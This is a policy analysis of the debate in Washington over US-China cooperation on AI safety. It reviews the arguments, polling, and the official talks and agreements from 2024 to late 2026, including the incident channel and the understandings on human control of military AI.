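# Is US-China cooperation on AI safety worth pursuing? The case against talks in Washington and the replies

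## What is the dispute, and who takes which side?

Cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety means any joint effort to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It can include meetings between officials, exchanges between scientists, a line for reporting accidents or, most ambitiously, a treaty. The dangers include the use of AI to make biological weapons or attack power and water systems. Another is loss of control, which means AI systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot stop. The two governments have talked about these dangers on and off since May 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a line of communication for serious AI incidents (the "incident channel"). People in Washington disagree about whether any of this benefits the United States.

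### The two countries and the vocabulary

American companies build the strongest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and Chinese companies follow some months behind. In May 2026 analysts at the US Commerce Department put V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them, and nobody can recall them afterwards. American businesses have adopted these models, and in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) two Republican committee chairs accuse China of trying to get US companies "addicted" to them.

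The American lead depends partly on compute, the processing power (mostly from advanced chips) needed to train and run AI models. Washington protects that advantage with export controls that restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The rules have shifted back and forth. In May 2026 the US government reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, the second most powerful chip from the American firm Nvidia (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, looser chip controls were among President Xi Jinping's chief requests when he came to Washington in September. This has raised fears of linkage, in which progress on one issue, such as AI safety, comes to depend on concessions on another, such as chips.

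Distillation is a second source of mistrust. It means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives the developer some of the stronger model's ability without the full cost of building it. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mainly Chinese, were running "industrial-scale distillation campaigns to steal American AI" (quoted in Fox Business, *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*).

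Contact between the two countries takes several forms, and much of the dispute depends on which form a speaker has in mind. Official talks, or Track I, are meetings on AI between the two governments. Unofficial talks, or Track II, bring together scholars, former officials and company staff, who cannot commit their governments to anything. Some of these run for years. R. David Edelman's *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) draws on his seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security. Others are single trips. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, staff of a US nonprofit describe six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, which persuaded them that a basis for structured dialogue existed.

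A formal agreement differs from both because it is a written commitment by the two governments to do something or refrain from it, whereas in talks they only exchange information. The September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

### Five claims, and what would bear on each

Opponents of cooperation often run several claims together, and so do its supporters. The claims need different evidence.

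- Talks are worthless. On this view the meetings yield statements and nothing else. The record of the meetings is the main test: whether either government did anything differently afterwards, and whether Beijing sent people who could discuss the technology. China's conduct under earlier agreements on other subjects also matters, though less directly.
- Talks are themselves harmful. A critic who holds this needs to show that Chinese developers learned something useful through a meeting, or that Washington held back a restriction on China in order to keep a meeting on the calendar.
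- Talks are acceptable, but formal agreements are harmful. Here the issue is verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. How much a cheat could gain before anyone noticed matters as well.
- Narrow cooperation is worthwhile. This holds if some dangers threaten both countries, neither can prevent them alone, and there are measures against them that would still pay off if the other side broke its word.
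- A joint slowdown is needed. The claim requires evidence that loss of control is near enough and bad enough to justify slower progress, that both governments could come to believe so, and that each could check on the other.

The claim that talks are worthless is hard to reconcile with the claim that they do harm. If technical knowledge can leak to China through a meeting, the United States can also learn about Chinese work. Former US officials made that argument to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, saying that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Critics who make both claims have to explain why only China would benefit. They could reply that the country that is ahead has more to give away, but that is an empirical claim and needs its own support.

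The supporters' claims can also be judged separately. A joint slowdown would need talks, a formal agreement and working verification all at once, while an incident channel needs a contact point on each side and some understanding of what counts as an incident. A good argument against a slowdown may therefore not apply to an incident channel, and an episode in which China broke a treaty is stronger evidence against a new treaty than against such a channel.

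### The skeptics

Few officials or their advisers reject all talks. Most prominent critics are conditional skeptics, who accept some contact but object to particular outcomes it might lead to.

An unofficial event drew some of the most open hostility to US-China contact itself. On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, held a discussion at the Capitol with AI scientists from both countries. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticized him for including the Chinese participants. Fox News described two of the guests as officials with links to China's science ministry, and commentary in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) suggested that Beijing was working through Sanders. Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with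 Xi, scientists could sit down with scientists. About two weeks later, Bessent went on CNBC to explain his own plans for official talks, so it is hard to read his criticism as an objection to all talks with China.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, comes close to opposing the talks outright. He told Semafor in May 2026 that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and argued that a dialogue would be harmful because it would probably involve theft of intellectual property. He allowed that there is "always the possibility" of a useful channel but said he could not see the path to one.

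John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Trump six days before the September summit to warn against concessions. He called China the country's "foremost foreign adversary" and asked for redoubled efforts to keep American AI and allied chipmaking technology out of Chinese hands. In the Reuters account of the letter, published by The Straits Times as *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026), he does not ask the president to refuse talks on AI. He does distrust Chinese promises. Speaking of an earlier trade truce, he told a conference held by Kharon, a company that follows sanctions and trade risk, that "they don't live up to their commitments." That is a reason to doubt agreements rather than to refuse talks, and he has focused on chips and distillation.

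Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, set out more exact conditions in *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026). He listed AI safety standards and cybersecurity among the subjects the leaders might discuss, and did not object to either. He advised officials to doubt that any "non-enforceable or non-verifiable guardrails will meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior." He wanted the president to reject any deal that weakened controls on chips or chipmaking equipment, and to judge the summit by what China did afterward rather than by the number of announcements. Taken literally, his wording leaves room for verifiable guardrails, though he does not say what those might be.

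Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, went further and offered a test for what to ask of China. On the eve of the Beijing summit in May 2026, he wrote to five senior officials that it was "wholly appropriate for AI to be on the agenda." In the same letter, which his office released as *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), he called the idea of an AI "grand bargain" naive, citing China's record of deception and the difficulty of monitoring compliance. Under his test, a policy is worth asking China to adopt if the United States would adopt it on its own for security reasons, even knowing that China might cheat. Guarding powerful models against theft by terrorists would presumably pass, because the United States benefits whatever China does. A cap on the size of American models would fail if it were acceptable only on the condition that China kept to one too.

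Banks takes the dangers of AI seriously but is skeptical about Chinese compliance. He wrote that there are unresolved questions about whether people can keep powerful AI systems under control, and also that America must be first to build AI that outperforms humans at AI research.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, most clearly states the view that talks are acceptable but signed agreements are not. In *AI Dialogue with China*, whose full title ends with "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", the institute welcomed the dialogue that Trump and Xi were about to discuss in May 2026 and named the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington as the model. It cited two twentieth-century treaties to argue that binding limits hold back the party that honors them. It also worried that negotiators from a finance ministry, keen to have something to show after a summit, could turn an exchange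 of views into a commitment.

### The supporters

Supporters of narrow cooperation accept much of this. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a modest exchange of technical best practices on cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, with no negotiation and nothing resembling arms control. The exchange would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander's position is close to R Street's, and they differ from Harding mainly in expecting an unenforceable arrangement to produce something useful.

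James Walkinshaw, a Democratic representative from Virginia, supports talks on the grounds of shared interest. In November 2026 he called for a "permanent, serious" dialogue, arguing that China's Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). Singer (2026), a specialist on China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that there will never be a good moment for US-China diplomacy on AI, but that 2026 was a much better one than 2024.

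Other Democrats want more than an exchange of information. On September 18, 2026, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, with 26 colleagues, wrote to the secretaries of state and the treasury. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists their four aims. A standing crisis channel and a dialogue between researchers are forms of narrow cooperation, and so, on most readings, is action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties. The fourth aim, "shared standards and red lines", could mean anything from a joint statement to a formal agreement, and skeptics who accept the crisis channel would want to know which.

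Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, go further. At the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026, Amodei asked governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting and said that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg describes the two men as favoring extensive testing, verification and a coordinated pace of frontier development, which is close to a joint slowdown but falls short of a general halt. She also notes that a few well-funded companies could meet such rules most easily. Amodei and Altman's commercial interest does not disprove their warnings, but it is a reason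 to examine their proposed remedy separately.

Sanders comes even closer to saying that the race itself has to give way. At his Capitol event, he warned that continued competition could lead humanity to "lose control" of the technology. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* contrasts his remarks with Washington's prevailing mood toward Beijing.

### A division inside both parties and the administration

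Senators do not divide clearly by party on this question. Blumenthal, a Democrat, was among the most doubtful senators Semafor interviewed, and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, was the most favorable. Lankford said the two countries needed dialogue to set parameters, "just so there is some kind of international agreement", which goes further than R Street would support. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details first.

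The parties agree much more readily about chips. Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips from China's military and surveillance agencies, has three Democratic cosponsors, Elizabeth Warren, Catherine Cortez Masto and Jeanne Shaheen, and two Republican ones, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). At a congressional hearing in June 2026, members of both parties supported keeping the American lead in AI (Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026). A politician can therefore support both competing with China and talking to it, as Banks does.

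The executive branch sent opposite signals within a single week. On September 22, 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of September 24, before he met Xi, he posted that "super intelligence", his administration's new name for AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is." He added that China took the same position and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" A few hours later Xi, standing beside him, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control." Meanwhile, Bessent had met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and said that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg concluded that the public posture and the private diplomacy are not fully consistent.

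Trump's position could be read as similar to R Street's, because he rejected rules on the technology and a notification line is not such a rule. But he spoke of guardrails in general and never drew that distinction himself, so officials below him have had little public guidance about which kinds of cooperation he would accept.

Some of those officials dislike the move toward rapprochement with China. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, China hawks in the administration worked to undercut the case for it before the May summit, with moves that included Kratsios's memo on distillation and new sanctions on Chinese firms.

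David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief White House adviser on AI, is only indirectly involved in this dispute. Like Trump and Senator Ted Cruz, he has argued that regulation could make America lose its technological lead, as Swartz (2026) notes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. His argument concerns rules for American companies. It is a strong argument against a joint slowdown or any formal agreement that would bind those companies, but it gives no reason to refuse an incident channel, which would leave them free to build what they like.

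### What Americans have told pollsters

Pollsters have recently asked mostly about cooperation with China in general or AI rules in general, and seldom about working with China on AI dangers.

Americans have become more open to cooperating with China in general. In a 2025 Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey, 53% said the United States should undertake friendly cooperation and engagement with China rather than actively work to limit its influence, up from 40% a year earlier. The public divides more clearly by party than the senators do, with 66% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans choosing cooperation. A June 2025 survey for the Committee of 100, a Chinese American civic group, asked about closer work with China's government on "diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries" (The Star, *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals*, 2026). Zhou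 (2026), in the state-owned *China Daily*, reports that 59% were in favor. Neither question mentions AI, and the support may not extend to technology. A survey on China by American Compass, a conservative think tank, found most Americans skeptical of sharing technology.

Polls show that many Americans worry about AI safety and that fewer put a high priority on competing with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026), an Associated Press report from October 2026, describes a poll in which 64% of US adults held that view. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same of competing with China. Gallup has found majorities in favor of multilateral cooperation in developing AI, though that could mean cooperation only with allies.

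When pollsters ask people to choose between AI safety and keeping the lead over China, the answers depend on the wording. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026, and Swartz reports that a majority preferred stricter regulation even when told that China might take the lead. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) reports that respondents to a Politico poll in September were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63% of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. "Regulation" and "slowing down" are different proposals, and the second makes the risk of falling behind more explicit. Both polls also asked only about America acting alone, so they don't show whether respondents who dislike falling behind would accept a limit that China had also taken on, as they might well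 do.

Many respondents also wrongly believe that China is ahead of the United States in AI. Pew Research Center surveyed US adults from June 22 to 28 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) and found that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were unsure. Someone who believes America is already behind may interpret "fall behind China" quite differently from someone who knows it is ahead.

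In an older survey, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), researchers asked Americans directly whether the United States should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an AI arms race, and whether it should invest more in military AI. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's view on one was almost no help in predicting their view on the other. Respondents who had first read about the risks of an arms race agreed significantly more with cooperation than with military investment. The survey predates every model in the present dispute, so its levels of support are only of historical interest.

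## What have the official talks produced since 2024?

American and Chinese officials are known to have met twice for talks on AI since the start of 2024, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents also discussed AI at four summits. These meetings led to a standing dialogue, the incident channel and two understandings about keeping humans in charge of military decisions. Each government has published only a few sentences about most of these results, and their accounts do not always match.

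### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The official talks grew out of a November 2023 summit between President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping in Woodside, a town south of San Francisco. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the meeting as the two countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between Beijing and Washington, and they authorized a diplomatic effort to begin in Switzerland in 2024.

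That effort produced one meeting, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for new technologies, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the North American department at China's foreign ministry, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries.

The Americans wanted to discuss what advanced AI might do, including whether people could lose control of it. Four attendees later said that the American delegation's high hopes ended abruptly because the Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic. China's foreign ministry said in its summary of the meeting that its officials had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and had called for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The White House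 summary did not mention the restrictions and said that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China.

Washington called the Geneva discussion "candid and constructive" and Beijing called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The talks produced no joint statement, cooperation project or new rules. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, still considers it a meaningful step that the two sides could discuss AI safety calmly at all. That is a low standard, and Geneva remains the best single piece of evidence for critics who say that talks achieve nothing.

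Biden and Xi reached a more specific agreement six months later, when they met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In separate summaries, both governments said that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The nuclear understanding was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it required little of either. The United States had already committed to human control in its 2022 nuclear policy review. Neither government defined human control, explained how the other could verify it, or signed anything. The understanding does meet the test Senator Banks later proposed, because the United States would want to keep humans in control of its own nuclear weapons even if China did not.

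### How AI returned to the agenda

After the Geneva session, the two governments held no talks devoted to AI for 28 months, until September 2026. Trump took office during that gap, in January 2025, and the two presidents took up the subject in May 2026.

By the spring of 2026, frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were finding software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale and urged the financial industry to prepare. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), published the day before the two leaders met in Beijing, accepts that earlier dialogues "ended in failure". It argues that a new one could go better because Chinese models would probably soon have similar abilities, and criminals could use a model built in either country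 to do harm anywhere.

In 2024 the Americans were asking China to worry about something that had not happened yet, but by 2026 they could point to software flaws that AI had already found. The threat to banks also falls within a treasury secretary's job, which may help explain why Bessent rather than a diplomat took charge of the subject.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. Bessent went with him and gave the fullest American account of the AI discussions. In a May 14 interview carried by The Daily Signal, he said the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a "protocol" of best practices to stop non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. He added that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead, and that Beijing wanted to talk because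 the United States was ahead.

The Chinese government confirmed only part of this in the following week. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the two presidents had held constructive discussions on AI and had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue" (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*, 2026). Both governments therefore publicly support the dialogue, but the protocol is less certain. Neither government mentioned the protocol in what it published about AI after the Washington summit four months later, and there is no public sign that officials ever wrote it.

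The two governments also described the summit as a whole differently at first. According to To Vima (2026), the White House initially presented it as a businesslike trade reset, while Beijing described a framework for "strategic stability" lasting several years. The White House moved closer to Beijing's wording in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) of May 17, saying that the two presidents wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and adding that it should rest on fairness and reciprocity. Chinese scholars were satisfied with the outcome. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with putting AI issues on a more pragmatic footing.

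### New York, September 20, 2026

It took four months to turn the agreement in Beijing into a meeting. In July, Reuters reported that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington on September 24, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted AI on the summit agenda because it feared that China was pulling ahead, especially after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July (summarized in Asia Times, 2026). This explanation was weak, since American frontier models were still some months ahead of Chinese ones, but it allowed Chinese readers to see the talks as an American request.

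The American aims for the meeting are better documented than the Chinese ones. A source briefed on the planning told Reuters that the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. It had also raised the idea of asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. In the same report, published by the Deccan Chronicle as *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), a White House official said that no AI meeting was planned for mid-September. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said on September 7 only that the two sides were in communication about AI (Shao and Feng (2026), in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

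A commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing also describes this imbalance, noting that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, so the United States was shaping many of the proposed topics. An agenda written largely in Washington does not fit well with the fear of some critics there that China uses talks to extract concessions on AI policy. It could also mean that Beijing had few goals of its own on safety itself.

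The meeting took place on Sunday, September 20, as part of a round of trade negotiations. He Lifeng, the vice premier responsible for economic relations with the United States, led the Chinese delegation. Bessent led the American one, joined by US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Officials discussed creating a channel for AI concerns, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026).

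The first Chinese account, a Xinhua report in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has three paragraphs on trade and then a single sentence on AI, which says that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues." On September 24 a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism", a series of negotiations then in its eighth round (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The two countries had already held talks on AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva in 2024, when the foreign ministry led for China. By 2026 the subject had moved into the trade talks, where negotiators also deal with tariffs.

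### The Washington summit and the incident channel

Xi's state visit ran from Wednesday, September 23, to Friday, September 25, and he and Trump held their main meeting on Thursday. The two governments published the results on AI in separate texts, the White House late on Friday and China's State Council, the country's cabinet, on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, which are nearly identical in substance.

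| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | exchange views on risks and benefits | exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

The channel is the best-documented result of the 2026 talks because both governments confirmed it in almost the same words. *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two items, the dialogue and the channel. Neither passage mentions the American proposals on cyberattacks and on companies policing themselves.

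The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI" throughout its own passage, so the difference in names is not just a matter of translation. The disagreement has no practical effect on the channel, but it shows that an American account of what Xi accepted can go further than what Beijing will put in writing. That is a reason for caution when only one side's account is available.

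CBS News also reports that the governments agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. It found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Two days after the announcement, a foreign reporter in Beijing asked Guo whether China was changing its position on AI. China had long argued for a broad, multilateral approach, with ethical guidelines and procedures for keeping the technology under human control, while the United States preferred a narrow focus on safety and warnings. The reporter said the new mechanism looked more like the American approach. Guo did not answer directly. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), he repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and said that China was also willing to keep in touch with the United States through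 the intergovernmental dialogue. His answer leaves room for both channels, so the bilateral one need not signal a wider shift in China's position.

The channel closely resembles the emergency line that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed to favor at Woodside almost three years earlier. Supporters of the talks can say that persistence worked. A skeptic could reply that the two governments took three years to agree in principle on a phone line, and that they did so more because much more dangerous models had appeared than because of any meeting in Geneva. The timing supports the skeptic's second point, since official talks on AI had lapsed for most of that period. Even so, both governments needed a meeting to settle the matter.

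### Shenzhen and the missing second round

Bessent said in a speech in New York on November 10 that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He said the dialogue had already begun, at Trump's direction, to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). China's public summary did not list testing or human judgment as topics, so only the American side has confirmed those parts of the agenda, although a short summary could easily have omitted them.

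Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In his opening remarks, Trump talked about Iran, the Strait of Hormuz, trade and American farmers, while Xi spoke of managing differences. They met amid new friction over chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) cites a consultant who said that farm trade was easier to advance than contentious issues such as AI.

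The AI result became public the next day, when Bessent told the television network CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. He counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

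These two statements describe different rules. If AI controlled a warship's missile defenses and could fire without waiting for a person, that would break a rule covering any military decision but probably comply with one covering only major operations. Bessent did not say what counted as a major operation or what "involved" would require. It could mean that a person approves each strike or, in a weaker sense, that a commander switches the system on and leaves it to run.

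On either reading, the understanding covers more than the one reached in Lima, which applied only to nuclear weapons. It is also harder to interpret, because in Lima both governments published matching sentences, while the wording from Shenzhen that Reuters reported is Bessent's own, from an interview. How reliable the commitment is depends partly on whether Beijing describes it in the same way, and the dispute over the term "super intelligence" shows that it may not.

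It is still unclear whether the second round of the AI dialogue took place. Both governments had said it would happen in or by November. On November 17, the day before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither had announced a date. In the Reuters report of his interview after the summit, Bessent describes an understanding between the presidents and does not mention a separate session on AI. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the next exchange. That conversation lasted an hour and also had to cover Iran, soybeans and tariffs, which would have left little time to compare methods of testing models.

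The new Board of Trade, which the two countries set up to negotiate tariff cuts, came out of the same summits as the AI dialogue. It held its first meeting on schedule, by video, on November 13, and China's Commerce Ministry announced this six days later. That is not proof of anything about the AI dialogue, but it makes an unannounced round somewhat less likely. If the round did not happen, both governments missed a date they had published.

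Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to discuss economic issues. They still have to finalize the tariff cuts and decide what happens to a trade truce that runs until January 10, 2027. Neither government is known to have announced any plans for AI at the summit.

### Who ran the talks

Diplomats and security officials led the Geneva meeting, and economic officials led the one in New York. Critics say the talks can achieve less because finance and foreign ministries have run them instead of engineers. A negotiator who cannot judge a test of a model's hacking ability cannot tell whether the other side's test is any good. R Street has a different objection, that finance officials might commit to too much.

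Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes the more detailed case, arguing that political will is not enough without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds, balance economic against security interests and authorize the next step. Without them, support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Turnover among senior American officials every four years makes this harder. The paper accepts that distrust and competition between the two countries remain fundamental, and it does not treat bureaucracy as the main obstacle.

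The incident channel fits this description closely. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after receiving an alert. Those decisions require people who understand the models.

The criticism is weaker when applied to the meetings themselves. News reports usually name only the heads of delegations, so specialists may have attended the New York meeting unreported. China sent officials from its science and industry ministries to Geneva, and that meeting still failed, apparently because the two sides disagreed about which problems mattered. Committing a government to a channel also requires someone of Bessent's or He's rank. Engineers become essential at the next stage, because an exchange of testing methods like the one Bessent described on November 10 could hardly work without them.

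### Statements, plans and procedures in use

The understandings from Lima and Shenzhen are statements by the presidents about what humans should control. Neither comes with published definitions or a means of checking compliance. The Lima statement is the stronger of the two because both governments put it in writing. A government could honor either one without changing anything it does, so it is very hard to tell from outside whether they have had any effect.

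The incident channel and the faster work on military crisis communications are procedures that exist on paper. Bessent's protocol against misuse by non-state actors barely qualifies, since he announced it but neither government is known to have published any terms. The exchange of testing practices is so far only an American expectation. The channel is only about two months old, so the lack of published rules may reflect slow work more than bad faith, though that explanation will be less convincing in a year.

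Only the dialogue is known to have been used, with one confirmed session under the 2026 arrangement, in New York. Neither government is known to have sent an alert through the incident channel, though they might well keep such a message secret.

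## Does China's record with earlier agreements show that talking is useless?

Critics who call talks with China futile point to decades of dealings over trade, hacking and military crises, as well as the short record on AI. They argue that Beijing agrees to talk because it wants to look like a responsible power, but then gives up very little and draws the talks out, because delay preserves a status quo that suits it. They also say that Beijing breaks off contact when relations sour over something else, so the two sides lose the channel when they most need it.

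Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, sets out much of this case in an essay published by ChinaTalk shortly before the September 2026 summit, though he rejects its conclusion. He adds that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity with the United States instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, which he considers the stronger parallel to AI. This helps the critics, because a country that expects to catch up has a reason to put off any limit until it does. Kimmel also says both governments may have reasons to "want to talk but do nothing", such as wanting something to announce after a difficult summit.

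The claim that China talks mainly to look responsible is hard to reconcile with the claim that it breaks off contact, because a government concerned with its reputation would hesitate to refuse a call in the middle of a crisis. Critics could reply that Beijing tries to impress different audiences at different times, but then its concern for reputation could explain either taking or refusing the call, and so predicts very little. The claims about small concessions, delay and broken contact are easier to test.

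### Eight promises on technology transfer

The strongest evidence that Beijing stalls comes from a long-running American complaint about forced technology transfer, in which Chinese officials press foreign companies to hand over know-how as a condition of doing business in China. When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it promised not to make investment approvals depend on such transfers. According to *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* (Morrison, 2019), a memo written for the Senate Finance Committee, China repeated the commitment in some form at least eight times between 2010 and 2016. Three of those were in 2012, the first during a visit to the United States by Xi, who was then vice president.

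The promises and the US complaint both changed little from year to year. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) raised forced technology transfer in every annual report on China's WTO compliance from 2002 onward. At the start of 2017, it wrote that its concerns "remained unaddressed, despite repeated, high-level bilateral commitments." Most of the eight promises came out of two standing dialogues between the governments, so regular meetings did not solve the problem and may have made it easier to postpone.

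However, Beijing could stall only as long as Washington kept accepting its promises. The United States never used the WTO's dispute system to challenge forced transfer, perhaps partly because American companies feared retaliation if they complained in public. In 2018 the Trump administration began to impose tariffs, which eventually covered about $370 billion of Chinese imports. The dialogues had not taken that option away. This case therefore supports refusing to accept the same promise twice, which a government can do while continuing to talk.

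### The 2020 trade deal

The tariffs led to the "Phase One" trade agreement, which Trump and a Chinese vice premier signed on January 15, 2020. The agreement is a useful test because it included a purchase target that anyone could check. China agreed to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at 2017 levels. *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022), by the economist Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute, shows that China bought $288.8 billion over the two years, or 57% of its total commitment of $502.4 billion. That was $13.6 billion less than two years of purchases at the 2017 level, so China bought none of the additional $200 billion.

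The promised increases below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), and the other columns from Bown.

| Category | Promised increase over two years | Share of the total commitment bought | Other causes of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | $32 billion | 83% | earlier Chinese tariffs |
| Manufactured goods | $77.7 billion | 59% | grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX; carmakers moving production out of the US |
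| Services | $37.9 billion | 52% | collapse of travel in the pandemic |
| Energy | $52.4 billion | 37% | too little American export capacity |

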